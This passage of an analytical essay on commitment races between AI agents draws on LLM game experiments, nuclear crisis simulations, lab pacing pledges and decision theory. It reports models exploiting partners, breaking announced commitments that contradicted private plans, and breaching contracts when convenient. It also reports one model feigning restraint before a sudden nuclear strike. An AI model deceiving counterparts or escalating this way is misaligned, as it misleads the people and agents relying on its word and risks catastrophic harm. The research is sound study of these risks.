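A company may be willing to wait much longer if its rivals have to wait as well. Anthropic is testing a 14-day period in which it won't use a new frontier model to improve the next generation. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, arguing that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. Anthropic's own period may be shorter partly because its rivals don't have to wait too, though it is also only a first trial.

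The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is adding to the pressure it wants to relieve. The company stays at the frontier partly so that others will copy its good practices, but staying there also encourages them to race. Amodei answers that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

A six-week delay sets a company back about a third of a doubling if capability doubles every four months, but six doublings if it doubles every week. The delays of 2026 are therefore not evidence that a company could wait that long during a very fast takeoff without falling too far behind its competitors.

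Companies have tried to show that they are exercising restraint, with limited success. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company that doubts its rivals gains little from such a promise unless someone can check that they are keeping it.

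In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, which it says meets its commitments under the accord. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had matched Anthropic's pledge in September to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of that promise. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from them. The arrangement may reveal a good deal about OpenAI's safeguards, but it is a slow way for a rival to find out whether OpenAI has stopped doing something.

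OpenAI's leaders also want common standards, so that companies that take more precautions don't fall behind. They propose to base capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't measure how an AI will behave in a negotiation, or whether it has the authority to make commitments on anyone's behalf. A company could respect a limit on training its next model and still let the agents it already has sign binding deals.

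## Would cheap extra thinking lead to better commitments?

Competition may leave an agent only a day before it has to commit, but an AI can do a lot of thinking in a day. Many current AI models can spend extra computation on reasoning before they answer or act, which researchers call inference-time deliberation. These models reason by writing text to themselves, which developers measure in tokens. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word.

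### How much thinking fits into a short window

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second and costs $20 per million tokens. It can write a million tokens, about 750,000 words, in 2.8 hours. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) puts the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis at 260,000 words over 43 hours of meetings. The model could write that much in just under an hour, for about $7.

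Those are round figures, and real speeds and prices vary by model. But a model ten times slower and ten times more expensive would still match the advisers' output in ten hours, for about $70. The comparison probably overstates the model's advantage, because advisers also think between meetings and a model's reasoning can be repetitive. Even so, $70 is very little to spend before making a threat that could start a war.

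During a six-week takeoff, one copy of the faster model could write about 270 million words at a cost of around $7,000. That is roughly a thousand times as many words as the advisers spoke.

A developer can also run many copies at once. A hundred copies that each write a million tokens finish in 2.8 hours and cost $2,000. One copy that writes all 100 million tokens in a single chain costs the same but takes 11.6 days. Parallel copies suit tasks that don't depend on each other, such as listing the kinds of agent one might meet and testing a draft policy against each. But a single chain is better for an argument in which each step builds on the last, such as finding a loophole in the policy, closing it, and checking whether the fix opened another.

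Spending more money can therefore shorten reflection only up to a point. If an agent's time scale of reflection, *T*, is ten days and half of the reflection has to happen in sequence, running more copies cannot bring *T* below five days.

Copies of one model may also share its blind spots. Suppose each chain has a 10% chance of thinking to ask for an explanation before retaliating. Fifty independent chains will almost certainly produce the idea at least once, but only about five will contain it, so an agent that follows the majority will discard it. If training has left the model unable to think of the idea, more copies won't help.

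Rivals can get the same speed and the same number of copies. As in the earlier example of a uniform speed-up, two agents that both think ten times faster may commit ten times sooner, with the same 76% chance that the first commitment is sound. More thinking also gives an agent more chances to learn too much about its rivals.

Still, cost and speed would rarely prevent an agent from thinking at length, even in a fast takeoff. They would matter if the agent had just minutes to decide, since the model above can write only 4,500 words in a minute. With a few hours or more, the important question is whether the extra thinking would improve the commitment.

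### What reasoning did in cooperation games

Several experiments have compared how language models behave with and without extra reasoning. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a public-goods game in groups of four. Each player either keeps its money or puts it in a common pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the player who gave it, but the group gains a dollar.

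GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but only 33% of the time when it worked through 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut its contributions by 58%.

The steps themselves may explain part of this drop. GPT-4o wrote them, and in one example the last step included making sure of its own interest, so the model was doing more than thinking harder about a neutral question.

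Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from four companies. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model contributed.

| Company | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on) | 99 | 93 |

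The Anthropic comparison best isolates the effect of extra thinking, because it uses one model with extended thinking off or on. It also shows the smallest effect relative to the model's baseline. GPT-4o and o1 are different models, so their training may account for some of the gap between them.

When the game ran for ten rounds, groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points and groups of only o1 earned 740. Groups earned less the more copies of o1 they had, but within mixed groups o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by taking advantage of them. Over the rounds, GPT-4o contributed less often and o1 more often, and in evenly mixed groups the overall contribution rate settled just below 50%.

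In a single round, a purely selfish player does best by keeping the money. The reasoning models seem to have worked this out, much as Kokotajlo's narrow kind of consequentialist would. But o1 was less aggressive than GPT-4o when one player treated another unfairly. It paid to punish the offender in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 98 for GPT-4o. An agent that won't pay to punish others may also be less likely to carry out a threat when doing so would leave it worse off.

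A second experiment had more complicated results. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public-goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, a player received 20 tokens of play money and chose between two groups, only one of which let members reward and punish each other after seeing who had contributed. A punishment cost one token and took three from its target.

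Each player would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed. Llama 3.3, a non-reasoning model, contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, about as much as people did in an earlier study. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

The researchers also ran one reasoning model, o3-mini, at three levels of effort, which comes closer to testing the effect of extra thinking alone.

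| Reasoning effort | Average contribution | Punishments for each reward | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| High (one run) | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 |

At higher reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more but earned less. Punishment is probably part of the reason, because each punishment destroys a total of four tokens. At the highest effort setting, the players earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. That result comes from a single run and could easily be a fluke, but it resembles Kokotajlo's story, in which two agents that care about fairness ruin each other by enforcing it.

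Later models show that reasoning doesn't always make AI selfish. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, based their choices mainly on how their partner was playing. They also cooperated every time in a game where cooperating was best for each player, a fact the ordinary models had failed to understand. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that removing explicit reasoning made models' behaviour much less stable from one run to the next. Reasoning may therefore help an agent understand its situation and act more predictably.

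But *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a less encouraging case, in which agents shared an objective and could help each other without losing anything. OpenAI's o3 often withheld its help anyway, and its reasoning used words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times, although the task involved no market or negotiation. The paper cautions that a model's written reasoning may rationalise a choice instead of causing it.

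None of these players could bind itself, and most could change course in the next round. The games also differ from Chicken. Players in a public-goods game have an obvious way to make everyone better off, which is for all of them to contribute, whereas Ann and Ben both want to avoid a crash but disagree about who should swerve.

How often a model cooperates may not predict how it bargains. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models on many games, including one in which two players each demand a share of a pot and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole pot. Four of Anthropic's leading models cooperated about 70% of the time, while two of OpenAI's newest small models did so between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. But when different models bargained with each other, their demands clustered between 32% and 51% of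 the pot, regardless of how cooperative they were in other games.

Most pairs of demands in that range are compatible. Two models that each asked for 32% would leave over a third of the pot unclaimed, while two that each asked for 51% would get nothing. The paper also found that cooperation varied more with the company that made a model than with the model's reasoning ability. So a developer may influence its agents' behaviour more through training than through how long it lets them think.

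### Threats, deadlines and broken contracts

Payne's study comes closer to the subject, because its models made threats and could do irreversible damage. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On every turn, each model assessed the situation and its own weaknesses, then predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

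The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times as much as Kennedy's advisers said on record. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and included eight kinds of concession. Across more than 600 choices, no model made a concession, even when it was losing badly.

Threats rarely worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action, anything from a show of force to a strike, the other backed off only 25% of the time. Two copies of Claude that considered each other highly credible reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

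GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It won none of its four open-ended games but six of its eight games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 17% of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one of the games with a deadline, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear attack just before time ran out. A simulated accident turned that attack into all-out war.

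Testing agents only without time pressure could therefore be misleading, because a model that seems patient when it has unlimited time may behave very differently when its time to reflect is about to run out. But the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. The models were also playing roles in which backing down could look disastrous.

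Payne also didn't run the same games without the reflection stage, so we can't tell from the study whether reflection made the models more or less aggressive. The study does show that a model can recognise a danger and act recklessly anyway. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then escalated sharply on the same turn.

Agents can also break the commitments they announce, as they often did in *When Agents Lie*. Those agents wrote a private plan before each announcement. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90% of the broken announcements already contradicted the private plan. More time to think before speaking wouldn't necessarily have made those agents more honest, because they had already decided to do something else.

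Models also disagreed about whether an announcement was binding. The resulting gaps in their earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. An agent could reason well about a rival's promise and still go wrong if it misunderstood what the rival meant by it.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) studied agents that negotiated contracts in ordinary language and then carried them out. The agents did worse than a simple program that made gradual concessions. They left out useful conditions for what would happen if circumstances changed, and they broke contracts when it suited them. Explicit instructions not to break contracts and the prospect of repeated dealings both helped, but often substantially reduced what the agents gained.

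This is more relevant to commitment races than the cooperation games are. A condition such as "ask for an explanation before retaliating" could have prevented the war in Kokotajlo's story. An agent that never thinks to add conditions to an ordinary contract might not add them to a threat either. However, commitment races require agents that bind themselves irrevocably, and an agent that breaks its contracts when convenient doesn't yet do that.

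All these experiments used models that existed by 2026, mostly in simple games. They give little reason to think that longer reasoning by itself leads to wiser commitments, but they can't rule out that much more capable agents would arrive at a good policy through reasoning.

### A policy for refusing unfair offers

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently capable agents would make better commitments. In his view, commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who claims to be committed. He illustrates this with the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a responder either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing.

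Suppose the responder considers $5 fair and the proposer offers only $4, keeping $6. If the responder always accepts, it rewards the greedy demand. If it always refuses, it gives up $4 every time. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then gets $6 slightly less than 5/6 of the time, so its average gain is slightly less than the $5 it would get from an even split.

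More generally, if the proposer wants to keep *k* dollars, where *k* is more than 5, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/*k*, so the proposer gets just under $5 on average, whatever the value of *k*.

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Responder's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | just under 83% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | just under 71% | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | just under 63% | $1.25 |
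| $1 | $9 | just under 56% | $0.56 |

The proposer can't avoid this by committing earlier. If it has already committed to demanding $6, the responder still refuses slightly more than one time in six. The policy is also milder than revenge, because the proposer loses only the deal when the responder refuses.

Yudkowsky's policy would also have helped the two AIs with different standards of fairness. In the earlier numerical example, the AI that followed the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution asked for 6⅔ units, while the Nash-following AI considered 5 fair. Under the policy, the Nash-following AI would accept just under 75% of the time (5 divided by 6⅔). If it made the proposal instead and asked for 10 units, the Kalai-Smorodinsky AI would consider 6⅔ fair and accept just under 67% of the time. They would usually have made a deal, and if not, they would have walked away instead of fighting a war.

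Each responder in this example gives up some expected gain to avoid rewarding what it sees as greed. This makes sense if it discourages greedy demands, but whether it does is the main point in dispute.

### Why careful agents might still disagree

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher on conflict between AI systems, objects that the policy works only if the other side adapts to it. The responder has refused to adapt to the proposer's demand to avoid being exploited, and it can't be confident that the proposer hasn't refused to adapt to the responder's policy for the same reason.

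Suppose the proposer chose its demand before learning anything about this responder, believing that some responders follow Yudkowsky's policy and the rest accept any offer. If the policy's followers accept a demand for $6 with a probability of 82.3%, the proposer gains an average of $4.94 from them and $6 from the others. Demanding $6 then beats an even split as long as more than about 6% of responders accept any offer.

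The responders could discourage the demand more strongly by accepting it only 80% of the time. The demand would then be profitable only if more than about 17% of responders were pushovers. But each extra refusal also costs the responder money. A proposer that has overestimated the number of pushovers may stick to an unfair demand that loses money, and the responder's sensible policy can't correct that mistake if the proposer never looked at it.

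Martín Soto, who has also written about bargaining between advanced AIs, argues that a proposer could use the same reasoning against the responder. It might announce that it will punish the responder in proportion to how far the responder's idea of fairness differs from its own. A responder that adapts will decide that $6 is a fair share for the proposer after all. Each side is then trying to shape the other's incentives, hoping the other will adapt.

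Yudkowsky answers that capable agents wouldn't reward an opponent for trying to outmanoeuvre them in this way, and would settle on policies that give neither side a reason to seek the upper hand. Soto replies that this is itself a standard of fairness, at a higher level. An agent that starts out believing that most others will predict it and give in has a reason to be stubborn, and Soto sees no reason to think such beliefs will be rare.

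More evidence won't necessarily correct those beliefs. Ordinarily, an agent that expected its opponents to give in would change its mind after meeting a few who didn't. In a commitment race, it may avoid learning about its opponents because the knowledge would weaken its position. Two agents could therefore think for a very long time, make no logical errors, and still act on the incompatible expectations they began with.

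Agreement on a general theory of rational choice might not be enough either. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues tested language models on problems in which someone has predicted the agent's choice. Some questions had uncontroversial answers, while others divided decision theorists. Models that did better on the uncontroversial questions tended towards evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what choosing it would indicate about the world. This hints that more capable models may converge on a theory.

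But two agents that accept the same theory could still model a negotiation differently, or disagree about which evidence about other agents is relevant. DiGiovanni distinguishes the theory an agent accepts from the procedure it uses to decide. Questions with answers written in advance can more easily test which theory an agent accepts than what it will demand from a powerful, unfamiliar agent.

Yudkowsky and DiGiovanni disagree less than it may sound. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that he doesn't know how to resolve a basic structural problem, and that he was describing properties a solution should have, not deriving one. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more kinds of counterparts will accept fair demands than unfair ones, but he doubts they will do so reliably enough to make work on the problem unnecessary.

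Kokotajlo also thinks truly rational agents would probably handle these situations well, but he worries about what people will build. An AI might pick up crude ideas about game theory early on, because they work in many ordinary settings. By the time it could adopt something better, it might already be thinking in terms of a race. He thinks it offers some protection that most agents won't start out as pure consequentialists. If many potential victims resist exploitation, bullying them will mostly waste resources.

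Human experience is only somewhat reassuring. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, points out that people often give in to threats, and that AIs that learn from people or defer to them might be no better. Kokotajlo agrees about AIs that defer to people, but he thinks an AI could learn from human history and still do better than people have, since people have developed many norms that let strangers cooperate without rewarding bullies.

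### When more thinking preserves a bad starting point

In 2025 DiGiovanni gave a more general reason why reflection might not correct an AI's early mistakes. He calls an idea a "wisdom concept" if it helps determine what counts as a catastrophic mistake but nobody can clearly verify who is right about it. Examples include what makes a belief rational, how to act when there may be possibilities one hasn't thought of, and which decision theory to follow.

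An AI can learn to write better programs by running them and seeing which ones fail, but it can't test an idea about rationality in the same way, because it needs some idea of rationality to judge the result.

DiGiovanni illustrates this with an imaginary conversation between two copies of a well-intentioned AI that faces no immediate danger and excels at everything for which people can provide objective feedback. One copy says there is a 0.213 probability that certain distant superintelligences make decisions the way it does. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind that number. The first answers that they have worked before, and the second asks what "worked" means and why past success should apply to such an unfamiliar question. They consider asking more copies to reflect, but realise they are already doing this.

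They next propose to idealise their developers' opinions, that is, to work out what the developers would have thought after ideal reflection. But they also need a standard for deciding which changes of mind count as improvements.

The same thing could happen when an AI chooses between bargaining rules. Suppose training leaves it with a strong feeling that options nobody was going to choose can't affect what is fair. This favours the Nash solution. The AI considers a thousand examples in which the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions disagree, judges each by that feeling, and becomes more confident in the Nash solution. A million copies would agree with it, but their agreement would add almost no evidence, because they all began with the same feeling.

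Handing the whole problem to a later, smarter AI might not remove the influence of the starting point, because the first AI would help choose its successor's training and decide which of the successor's conclusions counted as progress. DiGiovanni therefore thinks people should do some of this philosophical work before handing it over, though he leaves open how much.

Wisdom may be partly a skill that developers can train. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, argue that AI has become smarter but not correspondingly wiser. They emphasise metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. A wise agent would notice the limits of its knowledge, look for other perspectives, and check a plan for signs of disaster before acting on it. Current models can do some of this, but they often invent an answer instead of admitting they don't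 know.

The paper argues for research but doesn't show that such training would prevent bad commitments. In Payne's simulations, models could describe their own biases accurately without changing what they did, which suggests one difficulty. Developers would have to test whether an agent's doubts affect its decisions.

The earlier example of pre-emption shows why those doubts could matter. In that example, an agent that thought for long enough was almost certain to make a sound commitment. Suppose instead that a mistaken idea about fairness limits the chance to 70%, however long the agent thinks. If the agent knows this, it will never want to commit first, because that is worth at most 0.19 and following is worth 0.3.

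If the agent doesn't know about the limit, it will still be ready to commit at 1.45*T*. It will believe that its commitment has a 76% chance of being sound, when the true figure is 54%. It will expect to gain 0.3 by leading, but on average it will lose 0.09. Faster hardware would shorten *T* and make the agent commit sooner, but it wouldn't change the 70% limit.

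## Can an agent bind itself now and do the reflecting later?

An agent that must commit before it has thought enough could try to adopt a general rule rather than vow to demand a particular share. The rule would be to act, when a dispute arises, on whatever commitment the agent would have wanted to make at the start. The agent can adopt this rule quickly and work out what it requires later, when it knows more about fairness and about its rivals. DiGiovanni says that people fairly often give this as a reason not to worry about commitment races.

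### Keeping the steering wheel

The rule is a form of updatelessness, which means sticking to the policy that looked best from an earlier standpoint. Decision theorists explain it with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands tails. On heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails.

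Before the toss, being the kind of agent that pays is worth $4,950 on average. After the coin lands tails, paying gains nothing, so an ordinary agent keeps its money. A predictor that foresees this would have given it nothing on heads. An updateless agent pays, because paying was part of the best policy before the toss.

Standing firm in Chicken has the same structure. Ann had to throw out her steering wheel because Ben knew she would rather swerve than crash. If she is updateless and Ben can predict her, she can keep the wheel. Never giving way was the best policy beforehand, so she will drive straight, and Ben will foresee this and swerve. She doesn't need to make a vow, so she has no deadline for making one.

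An agent that binds itself now doesn't seem to need to avoid learning about its rivals. Responding to Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky wrote that an updateless agent should never have to stay ignorant of anything, because it can learn about its rivals and still react as its earlier self would have wanted, so the information can't be used against it.

DiGiovanni accepts the premises of this argument only for the sake of discussion. Acting on everything one knows is a useful habit for most decisions, and an agent would have to override it at the most dangerous moment. Its rivals would also have to believe that it will do so, and they can't see this the way a driver in a game of Chicken can see that the other driver has thrown away the steering wheel.

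### The opponent Alice didn't think of

The earlier standpoint may also have left out some possibilities. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin study an agent that goes updateless before it has conceived of every kind of opponent it might meet. They worry that a commitment race could push early AGIs into doing this.

In their version of Chicken, Alice faces a predictor that works out her whole policy in advance. By the clock, the predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before making her own. Each can swerve or dare, which means going straight. Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. (Winning was worth 1 in the earlier table, but the reasoning is the same.)

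A normal predictor makes its best reply to Alice's policy, so it dares if she would swerve when dared and swerves if she would dare regardless. A "crazy" predictor dares whatever she does.

Let *p* be the probability that the predictor is crazy. If Alice always dares, a normal predictor swerves and a crazy one crashes into her, so her expected payoff is −10*p*. If she swerves when dared, both kinds of predictor dare and she gets −1. She should therefore swerve if *p* is more than 1/10.

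| Probability that the predictor is crazy | Value of always daring | Value of swerving when dared |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −1 |
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10% | −1 | −1 |
| 20% | −2 | −1 |
| 50% | −5 | −1 |

Now suppose Alice has never considered that a predictor might be crazy. She plans to dare every time and is certain that the predictor will swerve. It dares instead, and she realizes only then that it might be crazy.

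This is awareness growth, which the usual rule for learning from evidence doesn't cover. An agent uses that rule to shift probability among possibilities it has already listed. Crazy predictors weren't on Alice's list, so she has to choose new starting probabilities.

At this point, an updateless agent asks what probability it should have given to crazy predictors at the outset, had it thought of them, rather than how likely the predictor is to be crazy now that this one has dared.

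If Alice's answer is 5%, always daring is still the best policy, so she still dares. But a normal predictor would have swerved in response to that policy, so this one must be crazy, and she is about to crash. She accepts this because the same policy would have won in the other 95% of cases. Someone who finds this absurd is objecting to updatelessness itself, not only to Alice's lack of awareness.

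If her answer is 20%, she swerves. A normal predictor can exploit this. It knows that if it swerves, Alice will never think of crazy predictors and will win, but if it dares, the surprise will make her think of them and swerve. So it dares, and Alice swerves. If she had been unable to change her mind, the predictor would have swerved instead.

The answer depends on how likely Alice thinks crazy predictors are, and nobody knows how to choose that probability. She might give equal weight to every kind of opponent, which would put crazy predictors at 50%. Macé and colleagues call that example unrealistic and suggest that she could instead consider what sort of evolutionary process shaped her potential opponents. Some philosophers propose that an agent should keep the ratios between its old probabilities when it thinks of a new possibility. That rule doesn't determine how much probability the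 new possibility should get, and critics reply that a new idea may be a reason to change those ratios.

### Three ways to respond to a new idea

Macé and colleagues compare three rules for an updateless agent whose awareness grows.

A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. Sometimes the plan doesn't specify what to do, for instance if the agent discovers that the action it planned is impossible.

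An ex-ante optimal open-minded agent revises its starting probabilities to what it now thinks they should have been. Out of the policies consistent with its past actions, it then follows the one that looks best under those revised probabilities.

An unexploitable open-minded agent revises its policy as its awareness grows, unless the revision would let an opponent exploit it. In that case it keeps to a policy that was acceptable before its awareness grew.

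The table shows how Alice fares under each rule if she decides that crazy predictors should have had a probability of 20%.

| Alice's rule | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 (it swerves) | −10 (crash) | −2 |
| Ex-ante optimal open-minded | −1 (she swerves) | −1 (she swerves) | −1 |
| Unexploitable open-minded | 0 (it swerves) | −10 (crash) | −2 |

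An agent is exploitable here if an opponent does best by making it aware of something, and its new best policy then does worse against that opponent than its old one would have. Alice's new policy gets −1 against a normal predictor, and her old one would have got 0. She can avoid being exploited only by daring regardless, which is worth −2 on average, compared with −1 for swerving, so no policy is both optimal and unexploitable.

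The conflict arises when changing the plan hurts the agent against the opponent that supplied the idea, but helps on average across all the opponents it might have met. If Alice is willing to swerve, she loses 1 point to normal predictors 80% of the time, an expected loss of 0.8. She avoids a crash the other 20% of the time and saves 9 points, an expected gain of 1.8. If she had settled on a probability below 10% instead of 20%, she would have kept daring under all three rules, and there would have been no conflict.

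Macé and colleagues prefer the optimal rule and accept that it can sometimes be exploited. They argue that an agent that trusts its revised probabilities has no good reason to choose a policy that is worse under those probabilities.

The crazy predictor is meant to stand for something more ordinary, such as an opponent that committed itself because of a standard of fairness the agent has never considered. Such an opponent caused the trouble in Kokotajlo's story of the two AGIs. If an open-minded AI had vowed to punish bullies and then met a decent agent with a different standard, it would ask what vow it should have made if it had known such agents existed. It might well conclude that it should have chosen one that spared them. DiGiovanni agrees that open-minded updatelessness would prevent a conflict that arises only because an agent overlooked another impartial standard.

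The AI would have to adopt the rule before doing anything irreversible. An AI that had already rewritten itself to punish bullies under a fixed definition would no longer be following the rule, and one that had already attacked could choose only among policies that begin with the attack.

### Racing to surprise each other

Kokotajlo doubted that open-mindedness removes the race. If agents change their policies when they learn of new possibilities, each has a reason to do something outlandish so that the others will take outlandish opponents seriously and give in. The agents would then be racing to make commitments to influence one another, which is the original problem.

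Defenders of the rule answered that if Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start, she would have wanted to swerve, and normal predictors would have exploited that too, so learning about them late leaves her no worse off than a fully informed agent. They also argued that the rule removes a reason to avoid thinking, because an agent that expects to judge its policy by its most informed starting point can safely make that starting point more informed.

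Kokotajlo replied that the same could be said of ordinary exploitation. A victim who gives in to threats might also have chosen to give in if they had known from the beginning that a threat was coming, but this is little comfort.

He allowed that the rule might at least make bullying harder. If Alice has already considered opponents that behave in a certain way, meeting one doesn't change her starting probabilities, so it doesn't change her policy either. Her policy can change only if an opponent behaves in a way she hadn't considered. An agent that has already imagined a wide range of opponents would therefore be harder to bully, which is a reason to do some reflecting early even under a rule designed to let it wait.

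### Demski's case for revising the starting point

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues against preferring an agent that never revises anything, even if open-minded agents can be exploited. Updateless decision theory (UDT) always maximises expected value as judged by a fixed set of starting probabilities, called a prior.

Demski begins with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin landed tails once, long ago, and the predictor returns every week to ask for another $100 because of that toss. If paying was right in the first week, UDT recommends paying forever. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, having given up $10,000 for the sake of a world that never existed, but several readers said they would happily keep paying.

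His main argument is about how an agent learns what situation it is in. In textbook problems, the agent's prior matches the problem by assumption. A real agent has to start with a broad prior that gives some weight to many strange worlds, then find out which one it is in. But an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) still cares about the worlds it has ruled out.

Demski imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance to a world run by lizards, who richly reward any agent whose policy is to act on everything it learns. An agent with this prior refuses to pay the mugger even when it can plainly see that it is on Earth, because refusing would have earned it a reward from the lizards.

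An invented example shows how this could affect Chicken. Suppose Alice believes that 20% of predictors are crazy, so she ought to swerve when dared. But her prior also assigns a 1% chance to a world whose rulers award 200 points to anyone whose policy is never to swerve. Always daring is now worth about 0 (0.99 × −2 plus 0.01 × 200), while swerving is worth about −1. She will therefore always dare and crash into crazy predictors, even though she knows the rulers don't exist.

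One reader pointed out that for every imaginary world that rewards a policy, there might be another that punishes it. Demski conceded that he had overstated how certain it was that imaginary worlds would prevent learning. He still thought it unlikely that the rewards and punishments would all cancel out, and expected that an agent with a carelessly chosen broad prior would often act more on these imaginary worlds than on what it knew.

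Demski calls one possible remedy Eventual Learning. The agent judges its policy by the beliefs it held some time ago, and that point in the past keeps moving forward. It is updateless about recent discoveries but eventually accepts every fact, so it eventually stops paying the mugger. Demski offers this mainly to show what UDT lacks, and doesn't insist that agents should follow it.

In a commitment race, the remedy would have a drawback. If Alice eventually accepts every fact, she will eventually accept that Ben has thrown out his steering wheel, and she will then swerve. Ben only has to commit far enough in advance, so the race would start at an earlier date.

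Demski also suggests treating the agent's possible worlds as parties that bargain with each other. Suppose the predictor will ask for money five times, the agent starts with $500 in either world, and the two worlds bargain by the Nash rule, which picks the option with the highest product of their final amounts. The agent then pays twice, which leaves $300 in the tails world and $20,500 in the heads world, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million, and paying all five times gives zero. Under this scheme, a strange world could still influence the agent, but it couldn't take everything. Demski calls this a rough sketch that needs working out.

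### Learning which prior is the right one

Defenders of strict UDT can reply that an agent must trust its own prior, because the prior is its best description of the world. Demski answers with a thought experiment about an AI built to act on humanity's prior. People have narrowed that prior down to two candidates and can't tell which is correct, but the AI could find out. If the AI acted forever as though the two were equally likely, the result might be catastrophic judged by the correct one. People would clearly want the AI to find out and then change its prior. Demski thinks any agent still working out what it ought to believe is in the same position.

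In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a reader objected that ordinary UDT can handle such cases. If an agent doesn't know which of two envelopes contains $100 but can work it out, the best policy under its original prior is to work it out and open that envelope, so it doesn't need to change its prior.

Demski agreed that this works if each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in its own world. He then described "nosy neighbour" hypotheses, which also assign value to what happens in other worlds. Suppose an AI thinks it equally likely that rainbows are what matters and that puppies are. Making rainbows produces 100 units of value if rainbows matter, and making puppies produces 90 if puppies matter. The AI will learn which is true before it has to choose.

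With ordinary hypotheses, making whatever turns out to matter is worth 95 on average, while making rainbows regardless is worth 50. But suppose each hypothesis gives equal weight to what the AI would do in the other world. Making rainbows in both worlds then yields 200 if rainbows matter, or 100 on average. That is more than 95, so the AI makes rainbows even after discovering that only puppies matter. An AI unsure whether the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard was fair might get stuck in the same way, however much it reflected later.

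Another argument for strict updatelessness is that an agent that will learn from evidence can foresee that doing so will sometimes leave it worse off, as in counterfactual mugging. It therefore has a reason to rewrite itself into one that doesn't learn from evidence. On this view, open-mindedness is unstable. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents would leave themselves unchanged either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT.

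One reader of the 2024 post doubted that a person deciding how to program an AI is in the same position as that AI making the decision a thousand years later with a computer the size of Jupiter. The two might rationally choose differently, because the person's choice resembles those of other people while the AI's resembles those of other superintelligences. Demski accepted that the theory might need an assumption to rule this out.

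*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a short reference entry that Demski edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. The difficulty is deciding which changes to allow.

### Every agent has to choose what to ignore

Soto argues that this question has no general answer. An agent that lets its actions depend on a piece of information can respond well to the facts, but others can use that dependence to steer it. Ignoring the information prevents this, but the agent may then do something foolish.

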